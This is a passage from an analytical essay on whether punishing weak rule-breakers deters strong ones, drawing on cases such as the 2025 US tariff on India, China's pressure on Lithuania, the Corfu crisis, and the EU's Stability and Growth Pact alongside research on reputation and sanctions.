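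Iraq was also attractive because it looked easy to defeat. In Bob Woodward's account of the discussions just after the attacks, Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, argued that the Iraqi regime was brittle and that overthrowing it was "doable". Meanwhile the United States chose diplomacy with North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear programme and could have shelled Seoul. These choices are equally consistent with a state wanting to make an example of a weak target and with one fighting where it expects to win easily.

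Reputation was probably one motive among several. The war also shows how badly a state can misjudge the losses it will suffer in punishing a target. About 4,500 American service members died in a country that the US government had expected to subdue quickly.

### India pays for Russian oil

In a more recent case, the United States wanted to cut Russia's income from crude oil to end the war in Ukraine. By 2025 China and India were the two largest buyers of that oil. On 6 August 2025 President Trump ordered an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying it. The tariff took effect on 27 August and brought the total on many Indian goods to 50%. Trump imposed no such tariff on China, although it bought more Russian crude than India did.

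When reporters asked why he had singled out India, Trump answered that it had been only eight hours and that they would see many more such penalties. This sounded like a warning to other buyers. But his officials soon gave reasons for leaving China alone:

- Vice President J. D. Vance said that China was more complicated, because the relationship affected many things that had nothing to do with Russia.
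- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that penalties for Chinese refining could raise oil prices for everybody.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Russia's share of China's oil imports had gone only from 13% to 16% since before the war, while its share of India's had gone from under 1% to 42%. He accused India of profiteering by reselling the oil.

Only Bessent's reason concerned what the two countries had done. It may have been sincere, but it is an awkward standard for a policy meant to reduce Russia's income, since Russia earns as much from an old customer as from a new one. Vance and Rubio were talking about sender cost. That spring China had shown how much harm it could do by restricting exports of rare earths, which American factories need for magnets, and in August the United States and China were extending a truce in their trade war.

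Trump's officials had explained publicly that China was different, which weakened any warning he had hoped to send Beijing with the tariff on India. After meeting Vladimir Putin in Alaska on 15 August, Trump said he did not need to think about penalties on China for the moment.

India called the tariff unfair and pointed out that others were buying the same oil. At the end of August, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years and met Xi Jinping and Putin. The dispute ended in February 2026, when Trump announced a trade deal and removed the extra tariff, saying that India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil. The tariff may have helped the United States get that concession. China made no such promise, which fits the idea that the United States had punished the buyer it could punish without much harm to itself.

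### Why weak states resist

Coercing weak targets can take a lot of resources, because they defy powerful states surprisingly often. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes this to the target's concern for its own reputation. A state that gives in shows that it can be coerced, and the powerful state may then make more demands.

Suppose a powerful sender demands a harbour that is worth 10 to the target, and the target would lose 25 by fighting. If the target expects no further demands, it will hand over the harbour. If it expects two more demands of the same size, it would lose 30 by giving in, so it will fight. The sender could avoid a fight by paying the target more than 5, or by asking for something worth less than 5 instead, but it has to know how many more demands the target expects. A sender that thinks the target expects only one more will estimate the target's loss from giving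 in at 20 and offer nothing, so the target will fight.

Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely. A strong state tends to underestimate how much the target values its own reputation, so it offers too little compensation. This could happen, for instance, if the strong state knows that it wants nothing more from the target and forgets that the target can't be sure of that. Strength can therefore make a threat less effective, even when the target has no doubt that the sender will carry it out. Pfundstein Chamberlain explains the same kind of defiance differently, arguing that targets doubt the sender's determination to win.

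His example is Finland. In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland to move the border back from Leningrad and lease it a naval base, and offered about twice as much land further north in return. Many Finnish leaders feared that these demands would lead to others, and Finland refused. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. It won by March, but more than 100,000 of its soldiers died fighting a country of under four million people.

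Punishing a state to set an example probably makes the problem worse, because the sender wants other states to see the target give way, and the target knows they are watching. Zhang suggests there may be a "resolve dilemma", in which both sides think they need to look firm and so find it harder to negotiate. A private demand would be easier for the target to accept, but other states would not see it give way, as the sender wanted them to.

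### Lithuania and the European Union

Lithuania's case shows how a weak target can bring in stronger friends. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese". Such offices elsewhere in Europe usually use "Taipei" to avoid suggesting that Taiwan is a country. China withdrew its ambassador and downgraded relations. In December Lithuanian exporters found they could not clear their goods because their country had disappeared from China's customs system. China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts.

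Lithuania was about as low-risk a target as China could find, with fewer than three million people and only about 1% of its exports going to China. But so little trade also made Lithuania hard to hurt directly, which may be why China targeted its supply chains. These ran through Germany and other EU countries, so punishing Lithuania effectively meant threatening businesses in much larger economies.

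The European Commission reported that Lithuanian exports to China were 80% lower in the first ten months of 2022 than a year earlier. The EU had taken China to the WTO in January 2022 over its treatment of Lithuanian exports. Taiwan set up a $200 million investment fund for the region and a $1 billion credit programme. Lithuania had left China's forum for cooperation with central and eastern Europe before the office opened, and Estonia and Latvia left in August 2022.

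The EU also gave itself a new way to retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which came into force on 27 December 2023, applies when another country uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or one of its members into a political choice. The Commission investigates, and member governments decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. If talks fail, the EU can raise tariffs, restrict investment or shut that country's firms out of public contracts. No single member can veto this, so the coercing country can't protect itself by winning over one government.

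China's treatment of Lithuania was only one cause of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Commission had promised such an instrument early in 2021, partly because of American tariff threats during Trump's first term. It published its proposal that December, in the middle of the dispute between China and Lithuania, which gave supporters an excellent example of the coercion they wanted to deter. If China punishes another small member state, the whole EU could respond.

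The backlash was limited. The EU had not used the instrument by the end of 2025. It suspended its WTO case in January 2024 and let it lapse a year later. German-owned factories in Lithuania complained about the loss of Chinese parts, and the Lithuanian president said in January 2022 that the office's name had been a mistake. Lithuania had not changed the name four years after the office opened, but later governments tried to repair relations with Beijing. China therefore did some real harm, but its pressure also left the EU somewhat more united and better equipped to respond.

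### The longer bill in the South China Sea

Beijing may also have underestimated the backlash from taking control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012. It judged correctly that the United States would not intervene. But the Philippines took its wider maritime dispute with China to international arbitration in January 2013, and in 2014 it agreed to give American forces access to its bases. In 2016 the tribunal rejected most of the legal basis for China's claims. President Rodrigo Duterte then sought closer ties with China for several years, which shows that the backlash was not automatic. His successor moved back towards Washington and in 2023 increased the number of bases open to American troops from five to nine.

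Ernst (2021), in *Costs of Coercion*, argues that people who see China's growing use of coercion as a sign of strength have overlooked its strategic costs. China has land borders with 14 countries and faces a chain of American allies and partners off its coast, so a neighbour it frightens can turn to other states for help. Zhang includes this danger in her theory and finds that it led China to keep its navy in the background after 2007.

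That restraint has since weakened. On 11 August 2025 a Chinese navy destroyer collided with a Chinese coastguard ship near the Scarborough Shoal while both were chasing a Philippine coastguard vessel. Thirteen years after the banana ban, China still had to use force to keep the Philippines, the ban's original target, away from the same reef.

Coercion may also harden foreign opinion. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, studied how people judge China's resolve in a crisis. People who thought China was strong also thought it more resolved, as deterrence theory predicts, but disliking China predicted this judgment about as strongly. A government might welcome this finding, since it suggests that the people it antagonizes will take its threats seriously, but Chubb warns that they may also become more opposed to compromise. The finding is a correlation, so people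 may instead dislike China because they think it is determined to get its way.

These delayed losses can make a weak target more damaging to punish than it first appears. In the three-target example, a sender that lost 5 by punishing the weak violator revealed almost nothing to the major power. If the sender also expects to lose 35 through retaliation by the target's friends, its total expected loss is 40, and punishing the weak violator reveals as much resolve as punishing the middling one. But this works only if the sender expected the retaliation and the major power knows that it did. Losses the sender didn't expect show that it misjudged the target, and may make it more reluctant to punish anybody next time.

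## Do observers discount toughness shown against the weak?

A government that makes an example of a weak state assumes that stronger states will learn from it. On 12 May 1975, less than two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Gerald Ford sent marines to recover the ship and its crew, partly to show that the United States was still resolute after Vietnam. Cambodia was one of the weakest opponents he could have faced. Soviet leaders, who were among those watching, might have decided that Ford was tougher than they had thought, or only that he was willing to attack Cambodia, or they might have ignored the affair.

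### Do governments look at the record?

Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threat by whether it has the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to what it did in earlier crises. He studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Press found no evidence that either group based its predictions on the other side's record of backing down.

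Jonathan Mercer argues in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Adversaries are pleased when a state backs down, so they credit the situation and the state doesn't get a reputation for weakness. They are annoyed when it stands firm, so they blame its character and it can get a reputation for toughness.

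If Press is right, a major power will learn nothing from a sender's record of punishing weak violators. It will compare the sender's stake in the rule with the trade the sender would lose by enforcing it. If Mercer is right, the record could help the sender, but only if the major power dislikes how the weak violator was treated. Soviet leaders might have seen an attack on a close ally as proof of American aggressiveness, but they had less reason to mind an attack on Cambodia, whose new rulers were closer to Beijing than to Moscow.

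Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) comes closest to addressing what a major power learns from events in weak states. Hopf studied how Soviet leaders interpreted American behaviour in the Third World. According to *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), he found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from that behaviour about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

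Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics have missed much of reputation's effect. Press treats an opponent's interests as an alternative to its reputation, but governments partly judge those interests from what the opponent has done. Once they decide that the opponent cares a lot about an issue, they may never mention the incident that convinced them. During a crisis they also have newer evidence to discuss, such as troop movements. The influence of past actions should therefore be easiest to see before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

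Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez in 1956 and later from Rhodesia that Britain would make a deal over colonial matters and not fight. This reasoning came up before the invasion. A historian who read only the records of the crisis itself would find no direct trace of it. (Costa Méndez was also wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.)

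Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then tested the effect of past actions on 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had used force and achieved all its aims. In their measure, either reputation faded to nothing over ten years. They controlled for each country's strength, alliances and tendency to get into disputes.

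A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some of the new challengers were the same countries it had yielded to. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded these repeat challengers, the increase was about 60%, so uninvolved countries seem to have reacted too, but less strongly.

Winning affected a country's risk of being challenged less than yielding did, which is the reverse of what Mercer's theory predicts. A country that had won the year before was about a third less likely to face a challenge than one with no victory in ten years. This pattern is closer to the three-target example, in which sparing a weak violator damaged the sender's reputation more than punishing one improved it.

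These are correlations, and a country may yield because of trouble its rivals can already see. They held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. That rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but not a recent decline. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also had no measure of how much each challenger demanded, so they would have missed a reputation that made opponents demand less but didn't stop them from making demands.

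They expected a reputation to matter more when the new dispute resembled the old one, and for territory it did. A country that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over something else had a far smaller effect that was not quite statistically significant. Weak and major violators of the same treaty break the same rule, so this result is encouraging for a sender that hopes to deter major violators by punishing weak ones.

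But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compare disputes by the countries, issues and leaders involved, not by the strength of the earlier opponent. They give the Second World War and the Prague Spring as examples of victories, and their measure counts both as the same evidence of resolve. Yet the Czechoslovak army did not resist the Soviet invasion that ended the Prague Spring in 1968, so NATO governments could hardly have learned from it how much the Soviet Union would sacrifice in a war against them.

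### What weak states learn from other weak states

In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2015) also argue that reputations matter, but they expect lessons to carry over mainly between similar cases. They examine American confrontations between 1991 and 2013 with the Bosnian Serbs, Serbia, Iraq and Syria, all much weaker than the United States.

Some of those opponents drew specific lessons. Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had watched NATO bomb the Bosnian Serbs for about two weeks in 1995. When the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned him in late 1998 that he faced massive bombing over Kosovo, Milošević replied, "I'm sure that the bombing will be very polite." He also told the German foreign minister that he could stand a lot of death and that NATO could not. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, and he gave in.

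Harvey and Mitton argue that Saddam Hussein misjudged the Americans in 2003 because he had seen them stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and use air strikes but no ground troops in 1998. On their account, he expected more air strikes, or at worst an invasion that stopped before it reached Baghdad.

Saddam and Milošević both knew that the United States would use force, but they inferred from its record a rough limit on how much it would risk and expected it to stay within that limit. This is the best historical evidence that observers discount toughness that carries little risk for the sender. They discounted it too heavily, though, since the United States went further each time than it had before. Neither was a detached observer, because Saddam had been the target in the earlier events and Milošević had been the Bosnian Serbs' patron.

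The Syrian case is less convincing. In August 2012 President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons would cross a red line. The Syrian government then used them repeatedly without any American military response. In August 2013 it killed about 1,400 people with sarin gas, according to Harvey and Mitton. Obama threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that the United States had no strategic interest in Syria that would have made the threat believable, so the threat's credibility must have come from earlier American interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya.

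They infer what Bashar al-Assad and Vladimir Putin were thinking mostly from the two men's actions. But both men could also see American warships in the Mediterranean and a Senate committee voting to authorize force. Syria handed over its declared stockpile by June 2014, but a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

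Harvey and Mitton cite work by George Downs and Michael Jones that explains why a major power might ignore such cases. Downs and Jones argued that a NATO failure in Kosovo or Macedonia would not seriously damage NATO's commitment to Western Europe. Only small states would have reason to worry, if they thought NATO valued them no more than the places it had abandoned. The same reasoning should apply to punishment, because a small state can picture itself in the weak violator's position, while a major power knows its own position is different.

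Fyodor Lukyanov, the Russian editor of the foreign-policy journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, has said something similar. When the journalist Julia Ioffe asked him whether Obama's decision not to bomb Syria had emboldened Putin to invade Ukraine, he said the two crises had nothing to do with each other. Russia was a nuclear superpower, he said in remarks quoted by War on the Rocks, and "this kind of rationale vis-a-vis Russia is senseless." Lukyanov is a commentator, not an official, and a Russian has patriotic reasons to deny that his country's decisions depend on what America does in Syria. But his answer fits what Hopf found in Soviet sources.

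### What sanctions teach the next target

There are more cases of sanctions than of wars, and sanctions are closer to what a treaty body would probably use. They also give the United States more chances to back down.

*Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg, 2008) opens with a failed American threat. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, American politicians threatened every year to end China's normal trading status unless it improved its treatment of dissidents. China did not yield. A business group estimated that carrying out the threat could eliminate 100,000 American jobs, and in May 1994 President Clinton gave up linking trade to human rights. Two years later the economist Rudi Dornbusch wrote that people around the world assumed the United States was unwilling to back its interests.

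But Dornbusch's conclusion was probably too general. The United States had shown that it would not accept heavy losses to punish a major trading partner over human rights. That gave countries that traded little with the United States no reason to expect leniency, and in 1996 Congress tightened sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya.

Kleinberg tested whether states are more likely to give in to a sanctions threat when the sender has usually carried out its earlier threats. She concluded that senders should protect their reputations. But in a sender's overall record, a threat carried out against a tiny economy counts the same as one carried out against a large economy.

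Peterson (2013), in *Sending a Message*, studied whether targets' responses to American sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000 depended on what the United States had recently done when an earlier target resisted. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if it had backed down, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had imposed sanctions.

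This is the asymmetry that the three-target example predicts for weak violators, but there may be a simpler explanation. Imposing sanctions shows that the sender will carry out its threats, but also that the previous target preferred the sanctions to giving in. A state that sees this may conclude that American sanctions are bearable.

A small average effect could also hide a large effect in a few cases. Suppose that nine in ten sanctions fall on weak violators and one in ten on a middling violator, which is more expensive to punish. In the three-target example, punishing a weak violator raised the major power's estimate by about 2 points, and punishing the middling one raised it by about 27. A researcher who averaged all the cases would find a rise of less than 5 points, and might wrongly conclude that punishment hardly mattered.

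The result for backing down is harder to interpret. If Washington mostly backed down from threats against important trading partners such as China, then weaker targets seem to have been emboldened by retreats from which they should have learned little. That would count against the idea that observers carefully adjust for what a punishment would cost the sender. If Washington mostly backed down from threats it could have carried out at little cost, the strong effect is what the example predicts. Peterson's comparison of backing down with imposing sanctions doesn't show which kind of threat Washington mostly abandoned.

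His observers were also states that the United States was already threatening, so they had a good reason to study its record. A government that is only thinking about breaking a rule may not bother.

Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, looked for effects on these onlookers. He used only American sanctions, because other governments were most likely to notice them. He identified third states that resembled the target, either because they were in the same region or because they also abused their citizens' rights, and checked whether their relations with the United States changed after the sanctions began.

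Venteicher found no direct evidence that these states had responded, but he was not sure this meant that sanctions send no signal. His data might have been too crude to show one, or governments might have understood the warning and not acted on it.

Relations with Washington are also a poor measure of whether a warning has worked. A frightened government might quietly release some prisoners while denouncing the United States more loudly. So his null result is only weak evidence that sanctions never work as warnings. But scholars had assumed for decades that they do, mostly based on individual cases, and he did not find the effect in a larger sample.

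The most encouraging evidence comes from sanctions against nuclear proliferation. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that people have underrated these sanctions because they looked only at the states that were sanctioned. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to states seeking sensitive nuclear technology, and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. These rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but states that depended heavily on the United States for trade and protection became less likely to start one. The states that still started programmes were mostly isolated and had less to lose.

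If Miller is right, sanctions can deter states that have not yet suffered them. It is less clear that punishing some states deterred the others, because every government could learn the penalty from the laws themselves. The states that stayed away from nuclear weapons were also the ones that the United States could hurt badly. A major violator can be this vulnerable too, since Japan was one of the world's largest economies and relied on American protection. But the threat of sanctions would have deterred Japan only if it doubted that Washington would spare an important ally. A major power that needs the United States less than the United States needs it has much less reason to be deterred.

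### Separatists who watch other separatists

Civil wars have more observers, because many countries contain several groups that might rebel. Barbara Walter found that groups were more likely to fight for self-determination after their government had made concessions to another group. Erika Forsberg (2013) tested this for the years after the Cold War and found that groups were no more likely to take up arms when others nearby had won separatist concessions.

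Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, tried to explain the disagreement. They argued that a concession should encourage rebellion only if the government made it after fighting, since otherwise it does not show that fighting works. They also expected only groups with a serious grievance to respond. They used data on 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013, and assumed that the effect of each concession halved every three years.

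When a government granted one group autonomy after an armed conflict, the risk of a new territorial war rose among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share of power. The increase was more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year and had almost disappeared after ten years. Groups that already had autonomy or a place in government did not react. Similarly, power-sharing deals encouraged further rebellions only when they came after a war, and only among groups excluded from power.

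Autonomy that a government granted without a war had no clear effect, but the estimate was very imprecise. Bormann and Savun found a statistically significant difference between this effect and that of post-war autonomy only when they used a more lenient test. The evidence that the effect of autonomy depends on violence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it depends on grievances.

India illustrates their point. In the 1950s Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru conceded new linguistic states only to moderates who rejected violence, and other groups made similar demands without organized fighting. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi's government began negotiating with extremists, and violent movements spread in the north-east. In 1989 a leader of Bodo rebels there listed three agreements that the government had signed with armed groups, and said they showed that it had "approved the methods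 employed for their objectives."

The Bodo leader had picked out the groups most like his own and noticed what had worked for them. Observers who can do this can presumably also notice that a sender punishes only states it does not depend on, but Bormann and Savun did not test that. They accounted for the size of the group deciding whether to rebel, but in their main comparison they did not separate concessions to strong groups from concessions to weak ones. They also studied governments that made concessions, and crushing a weak rebellion may not discourage a strong group as much as a concession would encourage it.

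### How people judge resolve in experiments

Unlike historical data, experiments can show what an observer would have thought if the sender had acted differently, at least when the observers are people reading about imaginary countries.

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) used a conjoint experiment, which describes invented cases, varies several features at random and measures how much each one changes people's answers. To judge a country's resolve, members of the American public relied heavily on its military capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, the signals it was sending and its past actions. They also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. A smaller study of elite decision-makers got similar results for costly signals and for democracies.

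This evidence offers some support to both Press and his critics, since people used present power and interests as well as the past. A record of punishing weak violators and sparing major ones may therefore help a sender only a little, because a major power can also see the sender's stakes and what it would lose this time. A coalition of democracies may have a further disadvantage, because people expect it to be irresolute to begin with.

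*Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* reports another survey experiment, with respondents chosen to resemble policymakers more closely than the general public does. It found that both states and leaders can acquire strong reputations for resolve. Much of the effect often came from the feedback described earlier, in which one side's caution emboldens the other. An easy punishment seems unlikely to start this process. If both governments know that it showed little about the sender's resolve, the sender has no reason to expect the major power to be more cautious afterwards.

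Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) found that a leader's personal reputation matters more when that leader has more influence over policy. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's record of backing down hurt it about as much after the responsible leader left office as before. The two results are compatible if most leaders in the historical data had only moderate influence. The 2018 experiment also suggests that people consider who made the decisions in a country's record, rather than just counting the times it stood firm. They could just as easily consider who suffered from those decisions.

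Forty-one Americans died in the *Mayaguez* operation, more than the number of sailors it set out to rescue. Joshua Schwartz's research gives a reason to doubt that such losses make a sender look more resolved, as the three-target example implies they should. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), he combined survey experiments in the United States and Britain with statistics and historical cases. He argues that fighting can make the public and its leaders less willing to fight again, and that adversaries can see this.

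Schwartz expects this war-weariness mainly when a war aims at regime change, involves few direct security interests, takes many lives and costs a lot of money, or ends in defeat. Vietnam is his main example. Schwartz's senders lose patience rather than running out of means as Treisman's do, but a major power would draw the same conclusion in either case.

A sender therefore has to choose an example that requires enough sacrifice to be informative, but not so much that its own voters refuse to sacrifice again. Sanctions may leave more room for this than wars do, since they seldom kill the sender's own citizens. Schwartz's evidence is about military force, so it doesn't show how quickly voters tire of expensive sanctions.

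The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in 2026, may test whether observers discount toughness shown against the weak. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, predicted that it would greatly strengthen deterrence because nobody would doubt American threats any more. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation pointed out that many Americans already opposed the war, which on Schwartz's theory could damage their country's reputation instead. Neither claim is evidence of what the Chinese and Russian governments have concluded about Taiwan or Ukraine. Their public statements are a poor guide because both governments have reasons to sound unimpressed, and the internal assessments that Hopf would have wanted are secret.

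### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies how much the punisher lost by punishing the earlier target and then measures whether a stronger observer expects punishment. Such a test would show directly whether observers discount toughness against the weak.

A survey experiment on this question would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe a sender and a major power that is thinking of breaking a rule. Each group of respondents would read a different record of how the sender had treated earlier violators, along with how much each punishment would hurt the sender. The researchers would then ask how likely the sender was to punish the major power.

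The three main views make different predictions. The figures below use the three-target example, in which the major power starts with an estimate of 40%, nobody bluffs, and senders occasionally spare a weak violator for unrelated reasons.

| The sender's record | If past actions don't matter | If toughness is a general trait | If observers adjust for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 40% | 40% | 40% |
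| It punished a weak violator | 40% | Well above 40% | 42% |
| It punished a middling violator | 40% | Well above 40% | 67% |
| It spared a weak violator | 40% | Well below 40% | 28% |
| It punished a weak violator and spared a middling one | 40% | Around 40% | 0% |

The most useful comparison is between punishing a weak violator and punishing a middling one. If both raised people's estimates equally, a sender could reasonably start with the easier target. If only punishing the middling violator raised them much, punishing the weak one would be wasted effort, at least as far as the major power was concerned.

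Diplomats and officials would be better subjects than the general public, but even they might answer differently if their own country were at risk. Researchers could therefore also return to the historical data, starting with Peterson's data on sanctions threats. For each threat, they could look up how much the United States traded with the previous target and the current one, and check whether punishing a minor trading partner made a major one more likely to give in.

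## What happened when international bodies disciplined small members and spared large ones?

The League of Nations, the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have all disciplined small members and spared large ones under the same rules. In each case we can see what the large members did next. One reading of the record is that each member learned whether the rules would be enforced against it, so the strong felt free to break them while the weak went on obeying. The opposite reading is that all members stopped taking the rules seriously.

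### The League: Greece pays twice

The League of Nations began work in 1920. Its members promised to take disputes to arbitration or to its Council before going to war, and to cut off trade with any member that broke this promise. Britain, France, Italy and Japan had permanent seats on the Council.

In August 1923, gunmen killed an Italian general, Enrico Tellini, and his party in Greece, where they were helping to settle the border between Greece and Albania. Mussolini demanded 50 million lire from Greece. When Greece refused, Italy shelled and occupied the Greek island of Corfu, killing at least fifteen people, according to New Histories (2011), a University of Sheffield history magazine.

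Greece appealed to the League, and many delegates in Geneva wanted it to step in. Italy replied that it had committed no act of war and that the matter belonged to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of the wartime Allies that had appointed Tellini's commission. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 23 to September 23* (1923) reported that Italy agreed to leave Corfu on 27 September, under strong pressure from France and especially Britain. But the ambassadors made Greece pay 50 million lire, the sum Mussolini had demanded, according to Century Ireland, a history site run by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Nobody ever proved that Greece was responsible for the murders, as The Spectator (1944) complained.

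In October 1925, two years after Corfu, Greece sent troops into Bulgaria and demanded compensation after a shooting on their border, much as Italy had done to Greece. This time the League's Council set a deadline for the fighting to stop and sent its own investigators, according to Papers Past's *League in Action*, a press report from that month. The Greek attacks stopped as soon as the Council's demand arrived, and the troops withdrew.

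The League's commission of inquiry found Bulgaria at fault for the original incident but Greece much more to blame for using force, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The commission set the penalty at £45,000, which the Manawatu Times' *Greece the Aggressor* (1925) broke down as £30,000 for damage and £15,000 for loss of life. Greece complained that the League had treated Italy differently, but paid by February 1926.

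Greece had therefore paid both when a stronger country invaded it and when it invaded a weaker one. It may have thought in 1925 that any country could do what Italy had done, but if so, it learned within days that it was wrong.

The League had to consider its members' interests as well as Italy's size. In 1923 France was occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and wanted Italian support. In 1925 Britain, France and Italy all wanted quiet in the Balkans, and none of them needed anything from Greece that was worth a quarrel with the others. The breaches were similar, and the main difference was how much the major powers stood to lose by punishing the violator.

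### Manchuria and Ethiopia

Japan sat on the Council that penalized Greece, so it had seen how fast the League could act against a small state. In September 1931 Japanese army officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, in north-east China, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy the region. The Council asked Japan to withdraw its troops, and Japan voted against the request. A League commission spent much of 1932 investigating. In February 1933 the Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt its report, which rejected Japan's case. Japan's delegates walked out. Japan then gave notice that it was leaving the League, and it kept Manchuria. In 1937 it went to war with the rest of China.

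The League never imposed sanctions on Japan. But Japan's case is a poor test of whether punishing Greece had deterred anybody, because the officers in Manchuria acted without their own government's approval and had little reason to care about the League. The League was also weak in East Asia for reasons unrelated to its record. The United States, one of Japan's main trading partners, was not a member, and the Depression had made governments reluctant to give up trade.

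Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 is a more informative case. Within days the League declared Italy the aggressor, and about fifty members went on to ban arms sales and loans to Italy, imports from it, and exports of some materials to it. But they kept selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain and France left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Both governments were afraid of a war in the Mediterranean and of driving Mussolini towards Hitler. Italy had conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, the members dropped their sanctions in July, and Italy left the League the next year.

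Hitler's interpreter later wrote that Mussolini had told Hitler an oil embargo would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia within a week. The remark is second-hand and Mussolini liked to dramatize, but it suggests that League members did not impose the sanction that mattered most.

By imposing partial sanctions, the members showed that they would lose some trade to enforce the rule but would not risk a war. Saddam Hussein and Slobodan Milošević later drew similar conclusions from limited American air strikes. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, while the members were still arguing about oil. He had other reasons to expect no resistance, since he could see how divided and unready France was.

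Italy may have learned from the Corfu crisis that the League would not punish it. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that the crisis showed force was still a usable policy despite the League's existence. Mussolini led Italy both then and when it invaded Ethiopia twelve years later, so he presumably remembered Corfu. But by then he also had more recent evidence from Manchuria and from his private talks with the French.

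Small members differed in how far they cooperated with the League after Manchuria. Peru, which had seized the Colombian town of Leticia in 1932, handed it to a League commission in June 1933, a few months after Japan's walkout. It did so partly because its president had been assassinated and his successor wanted peace. But Bolivia and Paraguay fought a three-year war over the Chaco region despite the League's efforts to mediate, and Paraguay gave notice that it was leaving the League.

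The clearest reaction came after Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. In a joint statement on 1 July 1936 about the duty to impose sanctions, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland warned that they would take into account how incompletely and inconsistently members were applying the League's rules. This was a threat to stop enforcing the rules rather than to break them.

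The League of Nations expelled only one member, a great power: the Soviet Union, in December 1939, for attacking Finland. By then the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler, Europe was at war, and the remaining members had little to lose by expelling it.

### Europe's budget rules

EU governments agreed the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997, at Germany's urging, to stop countries in the new euro area from borrowing too much. Deficits were not supposed to exceed 3% of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitored budgets and recommended action, but the member states' finance ministers decided whether to take it. A euro country that kept ignoring the ministers could be fined up to 0.5% of its GDP.

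In February 2001 Ireland became the first country to be reprimanded by EU finance ministers, for cutting taxes and raising spending during a boom, although it had a large budget surplus. The ministers acted under the EU's general economic guidelines, not the deficit rule. Ireland refused to change its budget, and the dispute faded when its economy slowed.

Early in 2002 the Commission proposed formal warnings to Germany and Portugal, whose deficits were both nearing the limit of 3% of GDP. The ministers let both off in return for promises. Later that year Portugal's new government discovered that its predecessor had run a deficit of more than 4% in 2001, and in November the ministers opened the first excessive deficit procedure. Portugal raised taxes and used one-off measures to get back under the limit for 2002. Its deficit was well above 3% again by 2005.

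The ministers opened procedures against Germany in January 2003 and against France that June. Neither country corrected its deficit in time, so in November the Commission recommended taking both to the last stage before sanctions. The ministers voted this down and suspended the procedures, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. In July 2004 the EU's top court annulled the suspension, but it accepted that nobody could force the ministers to adopt the Commission's recommendations. The governments rewrote the pact in 2005 to allow longer deadlines and more justifications for excessive deficits.

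There was an economic case for leniency. Germany had barely grown for three years, and deep spending cuts might have weakened growth further. The Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called the pact "stupid" in 2002. But large countries seem to have been favoured in other years too. Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg (2016) compared the Commission's draft assessments of national budgets with the versions the ministers adopted, and found that powerful states were better at getting their assessments weakened.

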